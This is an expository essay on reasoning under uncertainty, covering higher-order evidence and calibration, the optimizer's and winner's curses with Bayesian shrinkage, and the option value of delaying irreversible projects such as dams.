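Sophie Horowitz objects that level-splitting would let people build up false records of success. Suppose Anton, still believing the chef, works out doses for ten patients. If he is a level-splitter and the medical evidence is clear, he will be highly confident of each dose. Looking back over the list, he will conclude that he got all ten right. A doctor who is right 60% of the time would get all ten right only about once in 165 attempts. Suppose an unaffected doctor gets each dose right 99% of the time, and Anton initially thought there was a 1% chance that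 the mushrooms had no effect. If he counts the ten "successes" as evidence, that 1% rises to about 60%, even though nobody has checked any of the doses.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Sliwa and Horowitz show that a calibrationist can't do it. If Anton gives each of his ten answers a probability of 0.6, he expects to have got about six right, which is what he should expect given the chef's confession. A planner bootstraps if she counts her past decisions as successes merely because she still feels sure of them. Her record is evidence only if she can tell which decisions were right by some means other than her own confidence.

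Lasonen-Aarnio has since argued that we can judge Aisha's dispositions separately from her beliefs. Aisha's confidence about the fuel may fit her evidence, but someone disposed to ignore signs of impairment will usually do badly. This explains why Aisha seems reckless. The distinction seems less helpful with Anton's list, because if all ten of his beliefs are rational, it is still unclear why he can't draw the obvious conclusion from them.

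A mild form of akrasia is harder to avoid. In an example of Timothy Williamson's, Chloe looks at a clock with no marks on its face and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, but her eyesight isn't perfect, so she should give most credence to 20 and somewhat less to 19 and 21. She can work out that her credence should peak wherever the hand really is. Her credence in 20 is then right if the hand is at 20 and too high if it is at 19 or 21, but never too low. So she should suspect that, on average, she is more confident in 20 than her evidence warrants, and still keep the same credence.

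Anton is in the same position under Evidential Calibration. His credence in B is 0.6, and he knows that this is correct if the evidence favours B but that it should be 0.4 if the evidence favours A. His best estimate of the rational credence is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch between his credence and his estimate, and it doesn't allow bootstrapping.

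Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that akrasia must sometimes be rational if it is ever rational to be unsure what one's evidence warrants. For example, he has often found that he was overconfident in the theses of his earlier papers. He is still confident of the thesis of each new paper, but admits that perhaps he shouldn't be. Many planners are in a similar position.

### Whether heeding the evidence costs accuracy

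Calibrationism seems to make good reasoners less accurate. Before take-off, Aisha should expect whichever answer her readings support to be true 99% of the time. Lower Brier scores are better, and a credence of 0.99 in that answer has an expected score of 0.0099, while a credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Horowitz and Schoenfield both point out that heeding higher-order evidence predictably leads ideal reasoners away from the truth.

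Schoenfield rejects several easy calibrationist objections to steadfastness. Steadfastness doesn't require Aisha to use information she lacks, because she has the readings in front of her. Nor is it too hard for her, since her mind is in fact working perfectly. She can't *expect* to succeed, but that doesn't release her from the requirement. Suppose a sports fan knows that wishful thinking makes him overconfident half the time and that fear of disappointment makes him underconfident the other half. He can't expect to arrive at the credences his evidence supports, but his beliefs are still irrational if he misses them.

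Schoenfield's own reply distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. For someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late, the best plan to follow is "leave at 10:30", but the best plan to make is "leave at 10". The expected Brier scores show that the same distinction applies to Aisha's credences.

| Plan | If the pilot follows it perfectly | If she picks the right answer half the time |
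|---|---|---|
| Give 0.99 to the answer that the readings support | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |
| Give 0.5 to both answers | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The steadfast plan is much better for a pilot who is certain to carry it out correctly, but much worse for one who might make a mistake. Schoenfield's reply applies to anyone with good reason to think she is fallible, including Aisha, who is in fact unimpaired.

Horowitz has two doubts about this defence. Judging plans by their results might also favour "have a sandwich before reasoning", which doesn't seem to be a principle of rational belief. The best plan might also differ from person to person, so there would be no general argument for lowering one's confidence. These are serious problems for a theory of rationality, but not for a planner choosing a policy. She can adopt whatever improves her results, including eating first, and if the best plan varies between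 people, she only needs to know how often she herself is right.

Recent work has tried to explain why the conflict with accuracy arises. Standard Bayesian theory requires people to revise their beliefs by conditionalization, which means that when they learn something, they adopt the credences they previously held on the supposition that it was true. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) explains that a pilot on the ground thinks her later state of mind has no bearing on how likely it is, given a set of readings, that she has enough fuel. In the air she treats her state of mind as relevant, which breaks the rule. Schoenfield suggests that the opinions a person would reach by reflecting are like the ones she would reach by reading every paper within arm's reach. If someone moves the newspaper with the weather forecast, the opinions she would reach by reading change, although she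 has learned nothing about the weather. In the same way, hypoxia puts the results of good reasoning out of reach. Julia Staffel (2025) distinguishes the transitional attitudes that people hold while still thinking from the terminal attitudes they end up with.

The extent of the problem is also disputed. In 2022 Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order evidence. If they are right, and if Bayesian rules fail whenever there is higher-order evidence, the rules fail almost everywhere. Elmitt (2026) replied in a conference talk that this conclusion rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that Hedden and Dorst can be right without the rules failing so widely.

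### Doubting the rule itself

Suppose a planner is sure that evidence of unreliability should lower her confidence. She then learns that equally able philosophers have considered this rule and disagree with it. By her own rule, she should become less sure of the rule. But if she gives it up, she loses that reason for doubting it, so she takes it back, and the disagreement undermines it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the self-undermining objection. The rule can also seem to give contradictory instructions. If she gets evidence against both her view of the dam and her belief in the rule, she has a reason to lower her confidence in that view and a reason to disregard that reason.

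Elga replies that the rule does not apply to itself. He draws on an older argument that our most basic methods of forming beliefs have to recommend themselves. This stops the loop, but it may look like special treatment for the one belief that causes trouble. Christensen replies that the loop arises only if we also assume that a person should always follow whichever rule she currently thinks best. Without that assumption, the planner can doubt the rule and still be bound by it. She is then akratic, since she follows a rule she thinks may be mistaken. This is less of a problem than it first appears if Chloe and Anton can rationally live with some akrasia.

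Other philosophers suggest that one can commit to the rule without believing it. This fits a working policy well. A pilot, for example, can go through a checklist before every flight without being certain that it is the best one.

None of these replies helps someone who doubts all her reasoning at once, including her reasoning about how reliable she is. Sliwa and Horowitz leave this problem unsolved. Elga argues that people rarely have grounds for doubt on that scale. To conclude that all her moral beliefs are unreliable, a person would need an independent standard to judge them by, and she has none if she has set aside every moral belief. Doubt about particular kinds of practical judgement is easier to justify, because she can check those judgements against results that don't depend on her beliefs, such as whether a bridge she designed stays up.

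### Setting good reasoning aside

To lower her confidence, Aisha has to stop relying on a correct calculation that is still in front of her. Christensen calls this bracketing, and the principle that requires it is usually called Independence. Under Independence, she may estimate her reliability from her altitude, how tired she is and how hard such sums are, but not from how sound her calculation seems.

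Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy. A person could reason very badly, lower her confidence on hearing that she might be impaired, and no longer have any of her earlier mistakes count against her. Christensen answers that responding well to one piece of evidence doesn't excuse a bad response to the rest. Someone who reasoned properly at every step is still more rational than someone who began with a mistake, even if both end up with a confidence of 0.5.

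González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, denies that Aisha ignores any reason she has. His example is Jane, who correctly works out that she owes her friend Olga $55, then learns that she has taken a pill that probably impairs her arithmetic. The figures on her page still entail the answer. But he thinks a person possesses a reason only if she can rely on it competently, and Jane no longer can. She is like someone who can't find out that it is raining and so isn't at fault for not believing it. This argument works if an unimpaired Jane loses that ability just by getting misleading evidence about herself, but a steadfaster will say that she still has it and is only afraid to use it.

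Christensen thinks Aisha faces a dilemma, because rationality requires her both to believe what her evidence entails and to heed the evidence of her impairment. She can't do both, and the best she can do is lower her confidence, even though this violates the first requirement. Joshua DiPaolo instead holds that ideal reasoners should ignore higher-order evidence, while ordinary reasoners should respect it.

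It is also hard to say how much a person must set aside, because facts about her reasoning often matter, such as whether it led to an absurd answer or used a method she tends to get wrong. Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two versions of Independence. They reject the version on which a person must lower her confidence unless she has independent reason to trust herself, because it leads to scepticism about large areas of belief. On the version they favour, she must lower her confidence only to the extent that she has independent reason to think she is mistaken.

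### When certainty is the only warning

The choice between those versions matters a great deal to the water planner, who has no altimeter and may have only her feeling of certainty to go on. Under the stricter version, she should doubt herself until she finds some reason not to. Under the version that Vavova and Christensen favour, as under Roush's rule, her certainty is a warning sign only if she also has evidence that such certainty tends to be misplaced. A poor record, whether her own or that of people like her, would be evidence of this kind, as the altitude is for Aisha.

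Evidence of this kind can also come from someone else. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) examine how philosophers' accounts of higher-order evidence apply to successful cross-examination in court. A lawyer may weaken a witness's testimony by showing that the witness is unreliable, without offering another version of what happened.

DiPaolo points out that higher-order evidence usually casts doubt on a belief regardless of its content. Hypoxia casts doubt on whatever Aisha concludes, so she would have had the same reason to lower her confidence to 0.5 if she had worked out that she didn't have enough fuel. A red light, by contrast, casts doubt on the belief that a wall is red but not on the belief that it isn't. If a planner is right 57% of the time when she is certain, that figure applies as much to her certainty that waiting is best as to her certainty that building is best. She could treat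 the two differently if her record differed between them, for instance if she had been right 80% of the time when sure about waiting and 50% of the time when sure about building.

Lower confidence does not by itself favour the cautious plan. If Aisha's confidence that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii is 0.5, she should turn back only because running out over the Pacific is far worse than missing the trip.

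## Why the best-looking plan tends to be overrated

The pilot in the hypoxia case has to doubt her conclusion because something may have impaired her reasoning. But even a planner who reasons soundly can have grounds to expect less from her chosen plan than she estimated. Suppose her estimates are unbiased, meaning that for each plan the errors average out to zero. She picks the plan with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be an overestimate.

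Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They describe an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected value. The analysis seems fair to her, but she still feels a bit sceptical. Smith and Winkler think some scepticism is justified even if the analysts have done nothing wrong.

### How selection inflates an estimate

A plan's true value here means the expected value the planner would calculate with unlimited time and money. The estimate from a $50,000 study will differ from that value if a complete analysis would cost millions.

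Suppose three plans are all worth 0. A planner estimates each one separately, and her errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. Her estimates of any one plan average 0. But she picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since that plan is also worth 0, she should expect it to fall short of her estimate by 0.85. If the standard deviation were $100 million, the expected shortfall would be $85 million.

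The expected disappointment grows with the number of plans, though each extra plan adds less. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good plans: 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty plans it is about 2, according to a textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). A wide search can still be worthwhile, because it may find a better plan when the plans really differ. But the more plans the planner compares, the less they should trust the estimate for the one that comes out on top.

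The general proof takes one line and does not need normally distributed errors:

estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because the best plan is worth at least as much as the chosen one. The right-hand one holds because the chosen plan has the highest estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the average disappointment can't be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the planner is certain to pick the best plan.

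The effect is smaller when the plans' estimates share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the planner will pick a plan she has overestimated. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50%, and her estimate of the chosen plan is right on average. If a water planner uses one river-flow forecast for every dam, the forecast may be badly wrong, but its errors affect all the dams alike and so don't make any one dam look better than the others.

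### When one plan really is better

Three equally good plans are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, where Δ is the separation between neighbouring plans. The results in their paper were wrong because of an error in their simulation model. Tim Nieman, a consultant, alerted them to the mistake, and they published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The old figures still appear in some places, such as Ben-Haim's notes.

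| Separation (Δ) | Expected disappointment, 2006 paper | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment still falls as the separation between the plans grows, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. At a separation of 1.0, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time, but she should still expect her chosen plan to fall short of her estimate by 0.54. So she can often choose the best plan and still overestimate how good it is.

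An example in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous author titotal, helps to separate these two mistakes. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B 400. An evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, so A appears to save 450 lives and B 410, and the evaluator picks A. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, describes three ways to measure what goes wrong in such cases. Here, the estimate for A exceeds A's true value by 100 lives and the true value of the best programme by 50. Choosing A over B also saves 50 fewer lives, a loss known as regret. Regret depends only on which programme the evaluator picks, so correcting the estimate for A after choosing it would not save any more lives.

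The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the "curse" is an overly optimistic valuation and that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. That is fair when all the estimates are about equally reliable. His work on the subject, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, concerned decision trees, in which an agent learns which situation it is in and then chooses between two options. Anyone who values the whole tree by assuming the highest estimated payoff at each choice will overvalue it. This applies to cautious plans too. A planner who favours building in stages because she can pick the best next step later may overrate that flexibility if she values each later choice by its highest current estimate.

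### The winner's curse at auctions

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a closely related effect in 1971. In Thaler's (1988) explanation, several oil companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Each has an unbiased estimate of that value from its own experts. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid most, so the winner has probably overestimated what the rights are worth. Thaler suggests that teachers demonstrate this by auctioning a jar of coins to their students, since the winning bid will usually be more than the jar is worth. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* describes an experiment in which the problem grew with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the item's value.

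The arithmetic is the same as for the three plans. If three companies have independent errors with a standard deviation of $10 million and each bids its full estimate, the winner will overpay by $8.5 million on average. But the planner can see all her estimates, while a bidder normally sees only its own and has to work out what winning would imply about the others. A high estimate also doesn't make the planner pay more, so if the plans are equally good and cost the same, the curse only makes her expect too much from the one she picks.

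### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner had reason to expect before the study. She starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value of plans of this kind. Bayes' rule then gives her a new distribution for each plan, and she ranks the plans by the means of those distributions. If the prior and the errors are both normal, and the errors are independent, the new mean is a weighted average:

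corrected estimate = w × study estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1 / (1 + (error SD / prior SD)²)

SD stands for standard deviation. A noisier study gets a smaller weight w, so the result is closer to the prior mean, which is why statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose comparable plans have an average value of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. One study estimates plan A's value at 150, with a standard error of 40, and another estimates plan B's at 130, with a standard error of 10. A's standard error is twice the prior standard deviation, so the weight w on its estimate is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 110. B's standard error is half the prior standard deviation, so w is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the estimate shrinks to 124. B is the better choice because its estimate is 14 higher than A's after shrinking, although it was 20 lower before.

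The correction can't change the order of the plans if they have the same prior and equally large errors. Suppose plans C and D have estimates of 130 and 120, each with an error of 20. Both estimates get a weight of 0.5, so they move halfway towards 100, C to 115 and D to 110. C stays ahead, and the planner just expects less from both. The correction can still change whether a plan seems worth building at all. If either plan would cost 118, both seem worth building before the correction and neither does afterwards.

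Simulations by titotal show how much unequal errors can matter. In the basic version, an evaluator compared 30 charity programmes whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top programme by about 50 lives, or 25%, but picked the best one slightly more than half the time. In another version, half the programmes were "speculative", with the same spread of true effects but errors four times as large. The highest estimate then belonged to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and choosing it was a mistake in about 70% of runs. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

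Shrinkage gives the better-understood programmes a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones a weight of 0.2. With these weights, the evaluator chose a better-understood programme 90% of the time and was right in 75% of runs. The weight depends on the ratio between the errors and the real differences, so this isn't a general case against speculative plans. A class of plans that is twice as hard to assess as another gets the same weight if its true values are also twice as spread out.

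### Whether the remedy restates the problem

Picking the plan with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the problem back. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that it must, arguing that the adjustment only produces a new set of estimates. The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, so if a plan is worth 100, its estimates average 100. Correction makes them unbiased given the estimates instead, which means that the true values average 110 among all the plans that would receive a corrected estimate of 110. This prevents further bias because the planner knows the estimates but not the true values when she chooses, and each corrected estimate already allows for everything the studies reported. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this procedure also leads, on average, to choices at least as good as picking the highest raw estimate.

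Both results require the prior to match how true values arise. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Someone wants the coin that lands heads most often. Eight of her nine coins are fair, but she doesn't know this and considers every long-run rate of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely for each of them. The ninth favours heads at a rate she knows exactly, say 60%. She flips every coin twice. If any of the eight lands heads both times, Bayes' rule tells her to expect heads from it 75% of the time in future, so she prefers it to the 60% coin. There is a 90% chance that at least one fair coin will land heads twice and mislead her. She therefore picks the best coin only 10% of the time, less often than if she had chosen at random. Without the flips, she would have picked it every time.

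Another commenter replied that this is a fault in her prior, and that every method of reasoning fails when its assumptions are false. That is true, but it doesn't help the planner. Smith and Winkler's theorem guarantees only that she will not *expect* to be disappointed. Similarly, Dawid's theorem guarantees only that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated.

### Where the prior comes from

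Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, the post that started the forum discussion. He accepted that the solution may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its forecasts and results. Most charitable funders have no such records, and many of the causes they consider are new.

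Chris Smith borrowed the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It describes a tidy solution to a hard problem that turns out to require something people don't usually have, in this case a well-founded prior. Giving every possibility equal odds is sometimes sensible. If a friend is in a café one block to your left or right and you don't know which, you lose little by treating the two as equally likely. But it would be dangerous to assume even odds on whether a vitamin supplement becomes more or less effective per unit at three times the dose researchers have tested. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had suggested relying on an intuitive prior, because intuition draws on more information than anyone can write down. Smith thought this was reasonable but saw it as ordinary critical thinking, and he objected to calling it a Bayesian adjustment.

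Defenders of the remedy replied that a planner can't avoid the problem by refusing to state a prior. Taking the raw estimate at face value means setting w to 1 in the formula, which is correct only if the study has no error or the prior is infinitely wide. A planner who does this with dams assumes that a dam worth a thousand times the usual amount would be no surprise. Defenders also pointed out that informal methods have the same weakness, since someone who ranks plans by gut feeling will tend to pick one she overrates. A related "satisficer's curse" affects people who accept any plan that scores above a threshold. Chris Smith recommended favouring plans that look good under several models, but the plan that does well under the most models has probably been lucky in some of them. Smith agreed that informal judgement is not immune, though he thought that looking at a plan from several perspectives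 might reduce the disappointment.

One critic asked what advice Chris Smith would give someone choosing the best project that he wouldn't also give someone assessing projects picked at random. Learning more and using several models improve both kinds of estimate. Smith answered that these precautions take time and money, and are worth more where the optimizer's curse is likely to be serious.

The prior matters more in some decisions than in others. With a prior mean of 100, plan B beats plan A as long as the prior standard deviation is below about 46. With a standard deviation of 20, B wins as long as the prior mean is below about 123. The planner can choose without an exact prior if she can tell which side of these thresholds her prior falls on. Sometimes she won't be able to tell. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and proposes info-gap theory,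 a method for choosing the plan that can tolerate the largest errors and still do well enough.

The planner can also learn part of the prior from the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the average value of such plans as uncertain. It shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of her initial guess at that average and the average of all the estimates, which helps if her guess was poor. Learning how much the plans really differ is harder, because the spread of the estimates combines real differences with errors. If she treats shared errors as independent, she will overcorrect. titotal also warns that occasional very large errors make the curse worse.

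GiveWell doesn't apply an explicit correction, partly because of such difficulties, and believes its scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. It does discount some findings heavily, such as the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms, which it multiplies by 0.13 because the main evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks a full correction on top of this would count the same doubt twice, but worries that GiveWell still judges each programme separately and doesn't account for later choosing the best.

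### Checking with fresh evidence

A planner who can't find a good prior may be able to collect more data. If she has two independent, unbiased estimates of each plan, she can choose using one set and forecast the result using the other. The second estimate of the winning plan played no part in its selection, so it is unbiased. In the example with three worthless plans, the winner's first estimate averages 0.85 and its second averages 0. Averaging the two would only halve the overestimate, to about 0.43. Rerunning the original calculation with the same data would not reduce it, because the result would be the same.

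Holding back some of the data leaves the planner with less information when she chooses. Statisticians have looked for ways to avoid this. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops confidence intervals for options that people select because they performed best, such as the most effective policy in a randomised trial. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) uses all the data to make the decision, then estimates the resulting bias mathematically and removes it. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the raw figures made the portfolios look better than they were, and a standard method that repeatedly splits the data made them look worse, but the corrected figures were close to the truth.

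More sophisticated modelling doesn't remove the need for such checks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) warns against using the same fitted model to choose a policy and to predict how well it will do. Iyengar and colleagues' method requires many observations from the same process, which a water planner may have for river flows but not for the effects of building a large dam in her region. She can still commission a second study of the leading plan from people who use different data, which is a better check than going over her own figures again.

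### Estimated value and felt certainty

The optimizer's curse can occur without any psychological bias, because the error comes from selecting the plan with the highest estimate. A computer that ranks plans by noisy estimates will also tend to overestimate the one it picks. The noise can come from chance variation in a trial, a poor assumption or an arithmetic mistake. A planner who also tends to be optimistic about every plan will overestimate the chosen one even more.

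The curse also doesn't directly show how far she should trust her feeling of certainty, because the formula uses only the study's estimate, the size of its likely error and the prior. A planner who reluctantly picks the highest of three estimates should expect the same shortfall as one who picks it with complete conviction. The shortfall is largest when the plans are nearly equal in value, which may be when a planner feels least sure.

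The correction can still change how confident she should be that a plan is best. If she takes the studies of A and B at face value and assumes normal, independent errors, she should be about 69% confident that A is better. Once she includes the prior, that falls to about 24%, so she should prefer B. For C and D, which have equally reliable estimates, her confidence that C is better falls only from about 64% to 60%. She should still prefer C, but lower her forecast for it from 130 to 115.

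## The value of keeping options open

A planner with a corrected estimate of what to expect from a plan still has to decide when to commit to it. Even a worthwhile plan may be better delayed, because waiting keeps the choice open until the planner knows more. Economists call the gain from waiting "option value."

### The argument of 1974

The main argument comes from two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a similar analysis by Claude Henry. Both concern projects that nobody can undo, such as clearing an ancient forest. A conventional cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this calculation omits the value of keeping options open when the decision maker will learn more later.

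*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the example of a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 2 or 0. Its expected net value is 0, so the conventional calculation gives no reason to build or to refrain. Suppose the decision maker will know the payoff by next year. If she waits, she will build only in the good case, so she has a 50% chance of gaining 1. If a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today, waiting is worth 0.45.

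Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, prove the general result for a tract of wild land. The owner can develop it now, or preserve it now and decide again later, when she will know what preservation is worth. The proof rests on one inequality:

E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E means the expected value, or probability-weighted average. On the left, the owner learns the facts and then picks the better use in each case. On the right, she has to pick one use for all cases. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore what she learned. If she develops now, she will have nothing left to choose, so the prospect of learning can add value only to preserving.

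The argument doesn't assume that the owner dislikes risk, since she compares plain averages. An older idea, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion. Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964, and it concerns what people will pay to be sure that something like a park will still be there if they want it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) calls Arrow and Fisher's idea "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from Weisbrod's.

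Irreversibility matters because it often applies to only one of the choices. Fisher and Krutilla point out that a government could decide to drill Yellowstone's geysers for energy after protecting them for a century, but it couldn't restore them after drilling. Dams are also harder to undo than they look. Sediment collects behind them, and the banks of a reservoir can slide into it when the water level drops, as happened at Brownlee Reservoir in the western United States, so removing the dam wouldn't bring back the original landscape.

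### When to build the dam

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dam is worth 100 to the region if it is the right plan and −60 if it is the wrong one. The planner can build it now or wait a few years until new river records settle the question. If the dam turns out to be right, she will build it then, but it will be worth only 80 because the region will have gone without it in the meantime. If it turns out to be wrong, she will not build it, and the region will get 0. Let p be her credence that the dam is right.

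build now = 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

wait = 80p

Building now and waiting have equal expected value when p, the planner's credence that the dam is right, is 0.75, so she should build now only if her credence is higher than that. The threshold is 60/(60 + 20) because waiting costs her 20 if the dam is right and saves her 60 if it is wrong. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general principle that one should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. If waiting saved her 380 instead of 60, she would need a credence above 0.95 to build now. If the delay cost 60 instead of 20, any credence above 0.5 would be enough.

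At a credence of 0.95, building now is worth 92 and waiting is worth 76. At 0.57, the hit rate in Roush's example of a poorly calibrated expert, building now is worth 31.2 and waiting is worth 45.6. The dam would pass a conventional analysis in both cases, because 92 and 31.2 are above zero.

The planner can lose by being too certain or too doubtful. Suppose she feels 95% sure, but judgements like this one are right only 57% of the time. She builds, expecting a gain of 92, but gets 31.2 on average, which is 14.4 less than the 45.6 she would have got by waiting. Now suppose that her 95% is accurate, but a colleague talks her down to 57%. She waits and gets 76 on average, which is 16 less than the 92 she would have got by building.

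With these figures, too much doubt is slightly worse than too much certainty, and experiments suggest that people already tend to give up too much to keep options open. Suppose that some of the judgements the planner feels certain about deserve 95% confidence and the rest only 57%, and she can't tell which are which. Always waiting when she feels certain would be worthwhile only if more than about 53% of those judgements deserved the lower figure.

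### Two measures of the option

In the 1990s Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised another way to measure the value of waiting, based on financial options. A financial option lets an investor buy a share later at a set price, but the investor doesn't have to buy it. Similarly, a firm that hasn't yet built a factory can build it later but doesn't have to. Fisher argued in 2000 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was equivalent to quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two values differ, and Traeger worked out the general relation between them.

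In Traeger's account, quasi-option value is what learning is worth if the planner waits. It equals the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without expecting to learn. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what the chance to wait adds to the value of her best plan. It equals the most she can get when she can build now or later minus the most she can get when she must build now or never.

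The dam example shows how much the two can differ. To calculate quasi-option value, the planner has to know what the dam would be worth if it were built later without any new information. Suppose delay shrinks both gains and losses, so that a mistaken dam loses 48 if built later instead of 60 if built now.

| | Credence 0.57 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 31.2 | 92 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 45.6 | 76 |
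| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 25.0 | 73.6 |
| Quasi-option value | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 14.4 | 0 |

At 0.95 the quasi-option value is still positive, since the planner would learn something useful by waiting. But it doesn't make waiting worthwhile, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. Anyone who reports that an option "has value" needs to say which measure they mean, because only a positive Dixit-Pindyck value implies that the planner should wait.

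To decide using quasi-option value, the planner must first add it to what Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to build later without having learned anything. She should build now only if the dam's expected net value exceeds that total. At 0.57 the total is 20.6 + 25.0, or 45.6, which is more than 31.2, so she should wait. At 0.95 it is 76, which is less than 92, so she should build. Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck measure is the simpler guide to action, but that quasi-option value is more informative because it separates the gain from learning from the loss from delay.

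Arrow and Fisher originally thought of their value as a correction for a planner's mistake. Suppose a planner at 0.57 knows that she can postpone the dam but forgets that she will learn something in the meantime. She values building at 31.2 and waiting at 25.0, so she builds. A subsidy of 20.6 for waiting would raise her value for waiting to 45.6, which is what waiting is worth when learning is included.

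### How overconfidence hides the option

A planner who has done the calculation correctly needs no such correction, because the figure of 45.6 already includes everything she expects to gain by learning. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues as saying that someone who already plans each step in the best way "has no reason to calculate quasi-option value".

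A planner who adds the quasi-option value to the value of waiting counts it twice. Suppose her credence is 0.80 and she is well calibrated. Building now is worth 68, and waiting is worth 64, which already includes the quasi-option value of 9.6. If she added the 9.6 again as a precaution, she would wait and lose 4. She would lose the same 4 if she cut her credence to 0.70 out of modesty, because that would put it below the threshold of 0.75 for building now. So irreversibility gives a calibrated planner no reason to distrust her certainty. She should require a higher credence before acting, but the 0.75 threshold already accounts for that.

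An overconfident planner underestimates the value of waiting because she starts with too high a credence. In the dam example, quasi-option value equals 48(1 − p) for any credence p high enough to justify building without further study. This is the loss that learning would prevent multiplied by the chance that she is wrong, so it approaches zero as her credence approaches 1. A planner who feels 95% sure, but whose judgement deserves only 57%, values learning at 2.4 when it is worth 20.6. She can apply the theory correctly and still see almost no reason to wait.

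How much this matters depends on whether her real hit rate is above or below the threshold. In the invented record of 100 judgements, the planner was right in 28 of the 40 cases where she felt certain. If each had been a decision like the dam, building straight away would have gained 2,080 in total and waiting would have gained 2,240. If she had been right in 32 of the 40, her 95% confidence would still have been too high, but building straight away would have gained 2,720 and waiting 2,560. The discount claim can therefore be true of a planner without changing what she should do.

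### Good's theorem

Sometimes a planner can learn without waiting, for instance by reading a report already on her desk. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that she should expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before she decides as by ignoring it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to collect more evidence if a probability is always relative to the evidence a person has.

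The proof uses the same inequality as the argument about wild land. The planner can choose the best plan for each possible result. The average value of those choices can't be lower than the value of the single plan she would choose without seeing the result, and it is higher only if some result would change her choice. If the free report settles the question of the dam, then at a credence of 0.95, reading it first is worth 95 and building without reading it is worth 92. At a credence of 0.57, the values are 57 and 31.2.

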